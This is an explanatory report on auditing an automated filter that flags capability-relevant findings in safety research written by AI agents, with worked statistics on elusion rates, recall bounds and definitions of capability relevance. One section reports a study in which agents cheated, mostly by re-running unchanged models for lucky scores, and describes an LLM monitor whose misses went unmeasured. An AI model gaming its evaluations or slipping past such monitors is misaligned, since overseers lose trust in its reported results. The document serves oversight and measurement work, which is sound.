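# Estimating how many capability-relevant findings an automated filter misses, by random human audit of its unflagged outputs

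## What is being estimated, and why reviewing flagged outputs cannot show it

An audit for misses checks the documents an automated filter did not flag, whereas people usually check the ones it did. Experts read a random sample of the unflagged documents, count the items the filter should have caught, and scale that count up to the whole unflagged set. Lawyers do this with emails in litigation, and medical researchers do something similar when they give the definitive test to people whose screening result was normal. Here, the filter sorts safety research written by AI agents and flags results that could also make AI systems more capable. This application is newer, and there appears to be no published audit of exactly this kind, so most of the evidence on how to run one comes from litigation and medicine.

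### What the agents produce, and why a filter comes before the readers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search the web, write and run code, and act on the results. A research agent does this to answer a research question. In safety research, the question is often how to stop a model from doing something unwanted, such as lying under pressure.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) gives a sense of scale. The study used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, with five agents working in parallel on each for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a "mini-paper" before seeing any result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score, and started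 again. The ten runs produced 1,601 proposed methods, and a side experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards) produced another 1,188. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers.

Some of this work may also help people build stronger models. A technique that changes a model's behaviour efficiently without breaking anything else is useful whatever the behaviour is. Of the 1,601 methods, 63% included a component meant to preserve the model's general ability during training. One agent, assigned to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), added to the shared survey a recipe for teaching a model new behaviour with less forgetting of old skills. That recipe came from published papers, so it disclosed nothing new, but a new result of the same sort would interest anyone who trains models. *Measuring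 AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automation could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

An organisation that wants to share its safety results freely, but handle some with more care because they are capability-relevant, has to identify those results. A *capability-relevant finding* is a result in a research output that could help make AI systems more capable in general, under the written definition that the organisation's expert readers apply. Reading everything is rarely practical. At half an hour each, 10,000 outputs would take one expert 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. So the organisation uses a *flagger*, an automated classifier that reads every output and marks some for human review. The flagger is typically a language model with written instructions.

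The August 2026 study used a similar process, though its target was cheating. After each run, a monitor split every trajectory (the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions) into chunks, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored each chunk from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cheating. Each trajectory received its highest chunk score, and a 4 or 5 counted as an attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged trajectory in full. This review confirmed 39 cases of cheating, 2.4% of the total. In 26 of them, the agent had re-run an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

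Nothing in this set-up would have caught a capability gain. The monitor's instructions listed forms of cheating, such as reading hidden test data or tampering with the scorer. A separate check did measure capability, on tests of general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and instruction-following, but it rejected a method only when the trained model did clearly worse than the original on one of them. A method that raised all three scores would have passed. (So would one that lowered them a little: Chen and colleagues estimate that a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points before the check would reject it.)

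The study did not measure how much cheating the monitor missed. Its appendix gives the monitor's scaffold, scoring rule and prompt, but the researchers do not describe, there or in the main text, people reading a sample of the trajectories that the monitor passed. In its summary, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning. That is a decent reason to expect few misses, and it may well be right. But 1,562 trajectories were not counted as cheating, and if only one in forty of them contained an attempt, there would be 39 more cases and the monitor would have caught only half of the total.

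### Four cells and five rates

Suppose agents produce 10,000 outputs. The flagger marks 400 of them, and experts read all 400 and confirm that 100 contain a capability-relevant finding. Nobody has read the 9,600 unflagged outputs. Suppose 25 of these also contain a capability-relevant finding, though the organisation has no way of knowing this yet. For simplicity, assume that no output contains more than one finding and that the experts make no mistakes.

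| | Capability-relevant | Not capability-relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 25 | 9,575 | 9,600 |
| Total | 125 | 9,875 | 10,000 |

The 25 are the *missed findings*. Every rate that matters here is one cell or total of this table divided by another.

| Rate | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all capability-relevant outputs by all outputs | 125 ÷ 10,000 = 1.25% |
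| Precision | confirmed findings by flagged outputs | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% |
| Recall | confirmed findings by all capability-relevant findings | 100 ÷ 125 = 80% |
| False-negative rate | missed findings by all capability-relevant findings | 25 ÷ 125 = 20% |
| Elusion rate | missed findings by all unflagged outputs | 25 ÷ 9,600 = 0.26% |

Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to one. Medical writers say "sensitivity" where document reviewers say "recall".

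People confuse the last two rows, which both have 25 as the numerator. The filter misses one in five capability-relevant findings, but its elusion rate is only 0.26%, mainly because such findings are rare. Even a filter that flagged 400 of the wrong outputs and missed all 125 findings would have an elusion rate of only 1.3%. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, since the filter in the example sorts 96.75% of outputs correctly and one that never flagged anything would sort 98.75% correctly.

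A sample of the unflagged pile measures the elusion rate directly, and the false-negative rate then follows from it. Write *e* for the elusion rate, *U* for the number of unflagged outputs and *C* for the number of confirmed findings among the flagged ones. The number of missed findings is *eU*, and

false-negative rate = *eU* ÷ (*C* + *eU*).

With *U* = 9,600 and *C* = 100, an elusion rate *e* of 0.26% gives 25 ÷ 125, or 20%. Calculating this requires both reviewing the flagged outputs to get *C* and auditing the unflagged ones to get *e*.

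### What the flagged pile leaves out

Reading the 400 flagged outputs fills in the top row of the two-by-two table and nothing else. It yields the precision, 25%. The bottom row could hold almost anything:

| Missed findings | Precision | Elusion rate | Recall | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 25 | 25% | 0.26% | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 25% | 1.04% | 50% | 50% |
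| 400 | 25% | 4.17% | 20% | 80% |

The experts who review the flagged outputs would see the same thing in all four cases. Reading those 400 more carefully or getting a second opinion on each would not help.

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident. For each of 51 topics, they refined their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they saw was relevant, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall. The searchers were using 1980s keyword search, and a modern language model may well do far better. But their mistake was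 to judge the documents they hadn't seen by the ones they had, which had little to do with the software.

In medicine, the statistical version of this problem is called *verification bias*. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than people who test negative. In prostate cancer screening, the usual example, men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in their blood get a biopsy and men with a low level generally do not, so doctors know little about cancers in the second group. Researchers who compute sensitivity from the biopsied men alone will overestimate it.

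Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented case in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 a normal one. Biopsies find the disease in 50 of the 75 patients biopsied after an abnormal scan, and in 5 of the 40 biopsied after a normal one. The naive calculation counts only biopsied patients, so it gives a sensitivity of 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 with the disease, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50. Sensitivity is then 67 ÷ 117, or 57%. The audit calculation has the same form, with flagged outputs in place of abnormal scans and unflagged outputs in place of normal ones. An organisation that reads only its flagged outputs cannot make this correction, because it has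 reviewed none of the unflagged ones.

The correction works only if nothing except the test result influenced who got a biopsy. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they looked ill, one in eight is too high a figure for the other 360. Unflagged outputs that somebody read because the title looked suspicious, or because a colleague mentioned them, present the same problem. They are worth reading, but the rate of findings among them can't be applied to the other unflagged outputs. Choosing outputs by lottery avoids this, because the organisation then knows each output's chance of selection.

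Cronin and Vickers also show that a single patient can change the corrected sensitivity by ten percentage points or more. If 2 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had the disease, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with 1 it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. An audit of a rare kind of finding has the same problem, so it should report a bound along with its best guess.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial shows how large the unseen group can be. It enrolled nearly 19,000 men with low PSA levels, gave half a drug and half a placebo, and offered every man a biopsy after seven years, whatever his test results. According to *Getting It Right*, a review of lessons from clinical trials, more than half of the men with cancer in the placebo group had had normal PSA levels and normal physical examinations throughout. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* cites the same trial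 for the estimate that about 15% of men with a normal examination and a PSA below the usual threshold may have cancer. That 15% is an elusion rate. Neither number carries over to research outputs. The trial deliberately recruited men with low PSA, and many of the cancers were slow-growing and might never have done harm, so the size of the miss depends heavily on which cancers one counts. The method does carry over, because doctors learned about these cancers by offering biopsies to men whom the test had cleared.

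Sampling only the unflagged outputs misses real findings that were flagged but that reviewers then wrongly cleared. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery firm, describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a document-sorting tool reported 100% recall because a sample of its discarded documents contained nothing relevant. An expert then read a random sample of the entire collection, without knowing how the process had sorted it, and put recall at 64%. Much of the difference came from documents that the tool had sent to human reviewers, who wrongly marked them as irrelevant, so they were never among the discarded documents. In the running example, the equivalent would be real findings among the 300 flagged outputs that the experts cleared. These expert errors don't change the flagger's own false-negative rate.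 But if only unflagged outputs are sampled, they inflate the estimate of how much the whole process catches, which is presumably what the organisation cares about.

### Why a test-set score is no substitute

The developers of a flagger usually have a recall figure already, which they got by running it on a test set of outputs with known labels. This test is worth doing before deployment, but the result can differ from live performance in two ways.

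A flagger's precision depends on how common relevant items are. Test sets often contain a far larger share of them than live outputs do, because otherwise there would be too few to count. The flagger in the example has 80% recall and wrongly flags 300 of 9,875 irrelevant outputs, about 3%. At those same rates, its precision would be about 96% on a test set that was half relevant, but it is only 25% on the live outputs.

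Recall does not depend on the base rate in this way, but it does depend on which findings are in the test set, and somebody had already recognised all of those. If they came from the flagger's own earlier catches, recall will look nearly perfect because the flagger has already caught them. If experts invented them, or picked clear cases from published papers, the set will have too few of the indirect and half-stated results that a flagger is most likely to miss. Medical AI has a similar problem. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review on thyroid nodules, notes that many studies include only nodules that surgeons removed, because only those have a confirmed diagnosis. Models trained and tested on such patients probably look better than they would in the wider population that doctors have to assess.

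Tuning a filter against one test set makes the problem worse, because the gains may not carry over to other data. When Chen and colleagues let one team of agents optimise against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. These were training methods, not classifiers, so the parallel is loose, but a developer who rewrites a flagger's instructions until it does well on one test set is running much the same kind of search.

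Research agents also tend to repeat themselves. In the sycophancy run, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique. If a flagger fails to recognise a technique as capability-relevant and the agents start using it often, the same miss can recur in dozens of outputs within days, while the flagger's test-set score stays the same. Only a sample of the live outputs would reveal the additional misses.

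### The order of an audit

1. Fix the batch and the flagger. Record which version of the flagger, with which instructions and threshold, sorted which outputs. The estimate will apply to that combination and to no other.
2. Write down what counts as a capability-relevant finding, before anyone starts reading.
3. Have experts read all the flagged outputs under that definition. In the example this supplies the 100 confirmed findings.
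4. Decide how high a false-negative rate would be acceptable, and work out from that how many unflagged outputs the experts must read.
5. Draw that number from the unflagged outputs by lottery. These outputs are the *audit sample*. The chances can be equal, or higher for outputs that seem likelier to hold a miss, so long as someone records them.
6. Have *auditors*, the human experts who label the sample, read it without knowing how the flagger sorted each output. Mixing in some flagged outputs helps here, because a reader who knows that a machine has already cleared everything in the pile may expect to find nothing. Give some outputs to two auditors, to see how often they disagree.
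7. Scale the finds up to the whole unflagged pile, allow for the auditors' own errors, and compute an upper bound on the number of missed findings.
8. Convert that bound into a false-negative rate, using the confirmed findings from step 3, and compare it with the limit from step 4.

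## Writing a definition of capability relevance that auditors can apply

The flagger in the running example misses 20% of capability-relevant findings, but that figure depends on the definition of capability relevance the experts apply. Suppose they label the same 10,000 outputs three times, using a different definition each time, while the flagger marks the same 400 outputs.

| Definition | Confirmed among the flagged | Missed among the unflagged | False-negative rate |
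|---|---|---|---|
| Would change how leading developers train models | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Helps developers beyond what is already public | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Anything a developer could use | 220 | 780 | 78% |

The flagger did the same thing in all three rows. It is easy to adopt the last definition by accident, even though it may look too loose. A vague instruction to mark "anything useful for capabilities" could include every method that tries to preserve general ability during training, as most of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study did.

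No one appears to have published a definition for auditors of this kind, so an organisation will probably have to write its own. The flagger's instructions will also contain a definition, and if the two differ, the difference will cause some of the misses. These still count as misses, because the organisation wants to find whatever the auditors' definition covers.

### The 2022 worksheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a worksheet for researchers to fill in about their safety papers. By general capabilities they mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. If a method raises a safety score and general capabilities together, they call the gain in capabilities a *capabilities externality*. Six of the worksheet's questions deal with this:

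- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- In what way could it hasten general capabilities, or the onset of existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it improve general abilities such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or optimisation, or make research on them easier?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill under study?
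- Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, advancing other capabilities or the study of AI?

The first two call for a written answer and the rest are tick-boxes. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several example sheets, including one for their own 2021 paper on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, the researchers had modified a widely used software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote on the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but left the box that mentions efficiency unticked, reasoning that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

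That seems a fair judgement, but neither of those grounds is in the question, so somebody who took it literally would tick the box. This matters little to a researcher thinking over their own project, which is what the worksheet was for, but more in an audit, where a handful of ticks can determine the estimate.

### What the auditor judges, and what the auditor reads

Whether the Jiminy Cricket speed-up counts as capability-relevant also depends on the unit being audited. An auditor who judges the paper as a whole probably won't flag it, but one who judges each code change separately may.

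The false-negative rate also depends on the unit auditors count. Suppose the 100 confirmed outputs in the running example contain 150 findings in total, and the 25 missed outputs contain one each. The false-negative rate is still 20% if auditors count outputs, but it is 25 ÷ 175, or 14%, if they count findings. If 20 of the 25 missed outputs describe variants of one technique, the flagger has missed only six distinct ideas.

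The simplest unit to count is the output, because both the filter and the random audit work on whole outputs. An output counts once if it contains at least one capability-relevant finding. An agent's entire run is usually too large a unit, since a long run can produce dozens of methods and nearly every run would contain something. A single claim is too small, because a training recipe may make sense only when an auditor reads four or five claims together, and auditors would also have to agree on where each claim begins and ends. It still helps if auditors note which technique each finding uses, so that the organisation can tell 25 unrelated misses from one miss repeated 20 times.

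Auditors also need enough material to judge from. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI ethics and safety research, a language model sorted 69,290 papers from their abstracts alone. An abstract usually shows what a paper is about, but a modification to a software library would rarely appear in one. Auditors should have everything an outsider would get if the organisation released the output, normally the write-up, the results and the code, plus the agent's working notes if the organisation would release those too.

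### Topic, measured gain or expected effect

*Whose Safety?* uses a test by topic. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes by main focus (ethics, reliability and explainability, general machine learning, or safety), and put 4.6% in safety. Such a test is quick, and auditors would probably agree on most cases, but it is little use here because every output in the pile is about safety. A paper on making models more honest could contain a much better training algorithm and still be classed as safety.

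Auditors can also use measurements to judge capability relevance. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report their method's effect on a safety score and on a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Auditors should use the capabilities result where an output reports one. Many outputs won't, because a dataset, a proof or a debugging tool has no benchmark score of its own. Auditors can't run new experiments on every output they read.

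An auditor who asks whether a safety score is really a capability score could also get either answer, depending on the metric and the models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and says which were unsafe. They then compared the scores with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.71 when they scored R-Judge by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. It was 0.16 when they scored the same answers by specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly passed. For the first nine models alone, the specificity correlation had been 0.85. These correlations compare different models, whereas an auditor would want to compare one model before and after a change, so the figures themselves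 don't carry over.

Wang and colleagues also point out that MMLU and the GPQA set of difficult science questions measure static knowledge, not planning or tool use. A method that made agents much better at planning could leave both scores unchanged.

The remaining option is to judge an output by its expected effects, asking what a developer could do with it that they could not do before, or could do only with more resources. This definition covers tools, datasets and theory as well as training methods, and a benchmark gain becomes one piece of evidence among several. It is harder to apply because auditors must imagine how a developer would use a result, and they will disagree about that more often than about a paper's topic. It still seems the best choice because it addresses what the organisation is worried about.

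### Compared with what?

Research agents reuse a lot of published work. If auditors mark every output that contains something useful to a developer, they will mark many that only apply a well-known technique, and developers would learn nothing new from those. The definition therefore needs a baseline of what developers already know, so that auditors mark only outputs that add to it.

One candidate is whatever developers would soon have found themselves. According to *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from around the time of GPT-2, the best argument for not worrying much about spillovers is that if you don't do the work, someone else probably will, likely within six months. Its author had passed up ambitious capabilities projects and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards. The post still calls for systematic guidelines, partly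 because researchers who want to continue their work have a motive to believe this argument.

It may often be true, but auditors can't check it. They would have to forecast what hundreds of other researchers will do in the next six months, and two auditors who understand an output the same way could easily disagree about that.

Auditors can check whether something was already public on a given date. A definition could therefore count a finding only if it helps developers beyond what published papers and widely available tools offered when the agent produced it. This overcounts somewhat, because auditors will mark some results that AI companies already have but haven't published. Doing better would be hard without access to the companies' internal research, and smaller developers may not have those results anyway.

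### The dispute over spillovers

How strict all this should be depends partly on how much harm one thinks spillovers do.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues for strictness in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It holds that anyone who sees a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence should regard faster public progress towards it as obviously bad, and accept exceptions only when the case for them is overwhelming. People already gain money and prestige by advancing capabilities, so they will tend to find reasons to do it. One group can also go ahead without asking the others. Hendrycks and Mazeika take a milder view. They don't consider capabilities bad in themselves, but they would like safety researchers to avoid advancing them, since so many other people already do.

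Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, disagrees in a passage that Conjecture quotes to rebut. He argues that this kind of training mattered little commercially at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. In general, he expects accidental capability gains from safety research to be "a small part of total progress", because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed things up, and adding more people to a field brings diminishing returns.

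Suppose a tenth of all AI researchers work on safety, and their work speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as it would if they worked on capabilities directly. Then they contribute about 1% of overall progress. Giving up the most practical approaches to safety to avoid that 1% would be a bad trade. Conjecture would reply that what is obvious to one researcher is often not obvious to everybody, so some of these results would have taken much longer to appear.

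Some people who accept the small-share argument also conclude that an outside finding will hardly improve models' abilities in coding, mathematics or AI research, because companies already put so much effort into them. They worry instead about findings that improve dangerous skills which companies are *not* trying to build, such as spotting the holes in a system that monitors AI agents. This concern is reasonable, but it is about specific skills and not capability in general. An organisation that shares it should give auditors a second label, count it separately, and leave the first label unchanged.

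At least some safety research does not improve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. It made image classifiers more robust, but less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train. Some people still doubt that anyone can draw a line between safety and capabilities. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from early 2023, the head of OpenAI says of capabilities and alignment work that "they're almost the same thing". If that were true of all safety research, nearly every good safety result would be capability-relevant and a flagger would be pointless.

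Much of the disagreement between Conjecture and Christiano is about how soon developers would have found the same things anyway. That probably varies greatly between findings, and Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation. Both were writing before AI agents could produce thousands of pieces of safety research. The argument that there are few safety researchers is weaker now, although companies can use the same agents for capabilities research.

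Auditors don't have to settle any of this. They can record what a finding would let developers do, and leave the organisation to decide whether that is a reason to withhold it. The dispute then influences how large an effect has to be before it counts.

### One method under several definitions

Training a model to behave in a new way often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. Suppose an agent invents a training method that reduces forgetting during safety training. The original model scores 70 on a test of general skills. It scores 64 after ordinary safety training, 68 with the best published remedy, and 69 with the new method. The safety gain is the same in all three cases. The agent tried the method only on safety training, but nothing about it is specific to safety.

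| Definition or view | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | No | The output is about safety training |
| Gain over the original model | No | 69 is below 70 |
| Gain over ordinary safety training | Yes | 69 is five points above 64 |
| Useful to developers in itself | Yes | Anyone who adapts a model could try it |
| Useful beyond what is public | Borderline | It beats the published remedy by one point |
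| Conjecture's strict screening | Yes | It might speed up progress a little |
| Christiano's small-share view | Probably no | Other people would probably find it soon |
| Only unusual capabilities | No | Companies already want this |

The two rows about measured gain use the same data but lead to opposite answers, so auditors cannot apply "improves general capabilities" unless the definition specifies a baseline.

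Hendrycks and Mazeika would presumably see some good in this method, because they count making safety features less harmful to capabilities as a benefit to safety, since developers are more likely to adopt such features. Their worksheet also includes a question about how far a piece of work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. That question is sensible when deciding what to publish, but auditors should not let a safety benefit cancel a capability gain. If they do, the label will no longer show which outputs could help developers, and the audit will fail to count as misses some unflagged outputs that the organisation would have wanted to look at.

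Testing whether the method also preserves general skills while a model learns something else, such as programming, would probably resolve the borderline case. If it does, the method is a general-purpose training improvement, and most auditors would mark it as capability-relevant. Without that experiment, they have to judge from the description. A one-point advantage on a single test may be noise, so a cautious auditor might call it a small finding or none.

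### Yes or no, or a scale

Under a yes-or-no label, that method counts the same as a breakthrough in training efficiency. Two flaggers could each catch 100 findings, 95 minor and 5 major, and each miss 25. If the first misses only minor findings and the second misses 20 minor and 5 major ones, both have a false-negative rate of 20%, but the second has missed half of the major findings.

A short scale, perhaps with four levels, separates major findings from minor ones. Auditors would struggle to tell a 6 from a 7 on a longer scale. The organisation can still turn the ratings into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off, but it should do so before anyone reads the sample, so that nobody is tempted to decide afterwards that an awkward miss was too minor to count. Because major findings are rare, an audit gives a much less reliable estimate of how many of those the flagger missed than of the total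 it missed.

Auditors also need to know what to do when they can't decide. *Whose Safety?* instructed its model to choose ethics or safety in doubtful cases, because a second stage could remove papers the model had wrongly kept but could not recover papers it had dropped. That rule works well for a flagger, but it could inflate an audit's estimate, because auditors' answers go straight into it. If auditors find 2 clear misses in the sample and are unsure about 3 more outputs, counting every doubtful case raises the number of misses from 2 to 5. It is better to record "unsure" separately, send those outputs to another expert, and report the result both with and without any that remain unresolved.

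### Findings that matter later, or only together

No definition lets auditors recognise uses that nobody has thought of yet. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model. AI companies then began training models to do it, which improved them significantly. A reply to Conjecture's post questioned whether the delay slowed progress much. An auditor who saw an early description of the technique might well have taken it for a way to get better answers out of a game and marked it as not capability-relevant.

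Hendrycks and Mazeika faced the same uncertainty with a method for detecting anomalies, meaning inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. They noted that the method might one day help with active learning, in which a model picks the examples it will learn from, but they left the box unticked because there had been little crossover so far. Auditors can likewise judge by what a competent expert could foresee at the time, which makes the false-negative rate specific to the date of the audit. To find out how much the auditors failed to foresee, the organisation can keep the sample and have experts relabel it a year later, along with the flagged outputs, since some of those may also have become more important.

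Other outputs matter only in combination. Conjecture argues that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own small contribution to capabilities, the contributions would quickly add up, and that small early gains can have large effects later. A reply beneath *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the second point. If capabilities grow exponentially, it argues, an early gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time rather than having a growing effect.

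Suppose capabilities double every year and a finding raises them by 1%. Every later milestone then arrives log₂(1.01) years sooner, or about five days, whether it was one year away or ten. So the reply is right, at least for exponential growth. But a hundred such findings, if their effects multiply, would bring the milestones forward by more than 1.4 years. Auditors using a definition that excluded each finding as too small would record no misses.

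Random sampling is also bad at finding pairs of outputs that are harmless alone and useful together. If auditors read 500 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs, the chance that the sample contains both halves of a particular pair is about (500 ÷ 9,600)², or roughly 1 in 370. Even then, different auditors may read the two halves. It is better to let auditors mark an output as a possible building block and have someone search the whole collection for work that would complete it. The organisation should report any pairs found this way separately from the false-negative rate, which counts single outputs.

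### A sample codebook entry

This entry puts the choices above into a form auditors could use. An organisation that leans towards Christiano's view could raise the cut-off to 2.

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Unit | Judge one output at a time. Read the write-up, the results and the code changes. |
| Question | Could a competent developer use anything in this output to make AI systems more capable in general, or to do so more cheaply? |
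| Baseline | Count only what goes beyond papers and tools that were public on the date of the output. |
| 0: none | It offers no such help, or only applies known techniques. |
| 1: small | It modestly improves on a public technique. |
| 2: substantial | It would save a developer a research project of their own. |
| 3: major | It would probably change how leading developers train or run models. |
| Cut-off | Scores of 1 or more count as capability-relevant. Report scores of 2 or more separately as well. |
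| Ignore | The output's stated topic, its benefits for safety, and whether someone else might soon find the same thing. |
| If unsure | Write "unsure" and say what information would settle it. Do not guess. |
| Building block | Tick if the output might matter in combination with other work. This does not change the score. |
| Example: score 1 | A method that reduces forgetting during safety training, clearly beats published remedies by a small margin, and would probably work for other kinds of training. |
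| Example: score 0 | The same method, if a public paper already describes it and the agent reports no improvement. |

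## Drawing a simple random sample and bounding the misses

Once auditors have a definition they can apply, they can read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, and the organisation can calculate a range for how many capability-relevant findings the flagger may have missed. The calculation is simple, but the range is often uncomfortably wide. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every capability-relevant finding they read and never mark anything else as one. Real auditors make mistakes, and *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) points out that legal teams seldom get the independent judgements that a valid recall estimate requires.

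### Freezing the list and drawing from it

Before drawing the sample, the organisation fixes the list of unflagged outputs, which contains 9,600 outputs in the running example. An output added after the draw had no chance of being selected, so the sample provides no evidence about it.

A list can change after it is sampled, as happened in a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. In March 2023 Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its searches had left behind and found 2 that were relevant. By June the pile had grown to 662,502, and Deal Genius had not explained why its figures varied. Philip Favro, the court's special master, applied the sample's rate to the larger pile in his *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) and estimated that about 530 relevant documents had been missed. The original pile would have given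 about 490. The difference is small, but the calculation assumes that the 72,000 extra documents resemble the others, and apparently nobody had sampled them.

In a *simple random sample*, every possible set of 300 outputs has the same chance of selection. Usually, a computer gives each output a random number and selects the 300 with the lowest numbers. Taking the first 300 in a folder would favour whichever agents finished first. An organisation can also sample more heavily from outputs that seem more likely to contain findings, but that requires different arithmetic.

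*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproducible way to draw a random sample, built to estimate how many records in a database match a description. The system runs each record's identifier through a hash, a function that scrambles it into a random-looking number, and keeps the 1,000 records with the smallest results. The hash depends on a seed derived from the query, so anyone who repeats the query gets the same sample and can't redraw for a more favorable one. An audit could use the same method if the seed is fixed before anyone looks at the outputs.

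Auditors also shouldn't replace an output they can't open or follow, since such outputs may differ from the rest. The *SignalCount* system discards its whole read when part of it fails, because a partial sample would favour whatever loaded fastest. Auditors can instead keep the output in the sample and count it as a possible miss until someone can read it.

### When the auditors find nothing

Suppose the auditors read 300 unflagged outputs and none contains a capability-relevant finding. The obvious estimate is that the flagger missed nothing, so its recall is 100%.

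Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples often give this impression wrongly. He adds that people who evaluate their own work by a single best guess have a perverse incentive to sample less, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss. In the running example, where the flagger has missed 25 findings, a sample of 30 outputs takes two days to read and would contain none of them 92% of the time, in which case the organisation could report perfect recall.

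A bound removes that incentive. Write *p* for the share of unflagged outputs that contain a finding. One output drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* outputs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which an empty sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300 this gives *p* = 0.99%, or about 95 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs. If the true share were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such audits would find no misses.

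Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 300 clean outputs, it gives 1%. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives an intuitive version of the rule, which is that if you read enough items to find three bad ones on average, you will see at least one about 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

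The 95% describes how the method performs over many audits. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the flagger missed fewer than 95 findings in this batch. Calculating that probability would require some prior belief about how good the flagger is.

The bound on the rate depends on how many outputs the auditors read and hardly at all on the list's length. Rivest therefore objects to rules such as "check 1% of everything". If a 1% sample contains no bad items, the full list could still contain about 300, whatever its length, because the bound on the rate is 3 ÷ (1% of the list's length), and multiplying that by the list's length gives 300. That might be tolerable in a list of a million, but in the running example the auditors would read 96 outputs and the false-negative rate could still be 75%.

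### Correcting for a finite list

The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* treats every draw as though the previous output had gone back into the pile. In reality auditors don't read the same output twice, so each clean one slightly raises the chance that the next contains a finding. If *b* of the *U* unflagged outputs contain a finding, the probability that a sample of *n* includes none of them is

(*U* − *b*)/*U* × (*U* − *b* − 1)/(*U* − 1) × … × (*U* − *b* − *n* + 1)/(*U* − *n* + 1).

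This comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which covers drawing without replacement. A computer can try increasing values of *b* until the product falls to 5%. With *U* = 9,600 and *n* = 300, that happens at about *b* = 94, so up to about 94 missed findings remain possible after 300 reads that find no misses. Since the experts confirmed 100 findings among the flagged outputs, the false-negative rate could be as high as 94 ÷ 194, or 48%.

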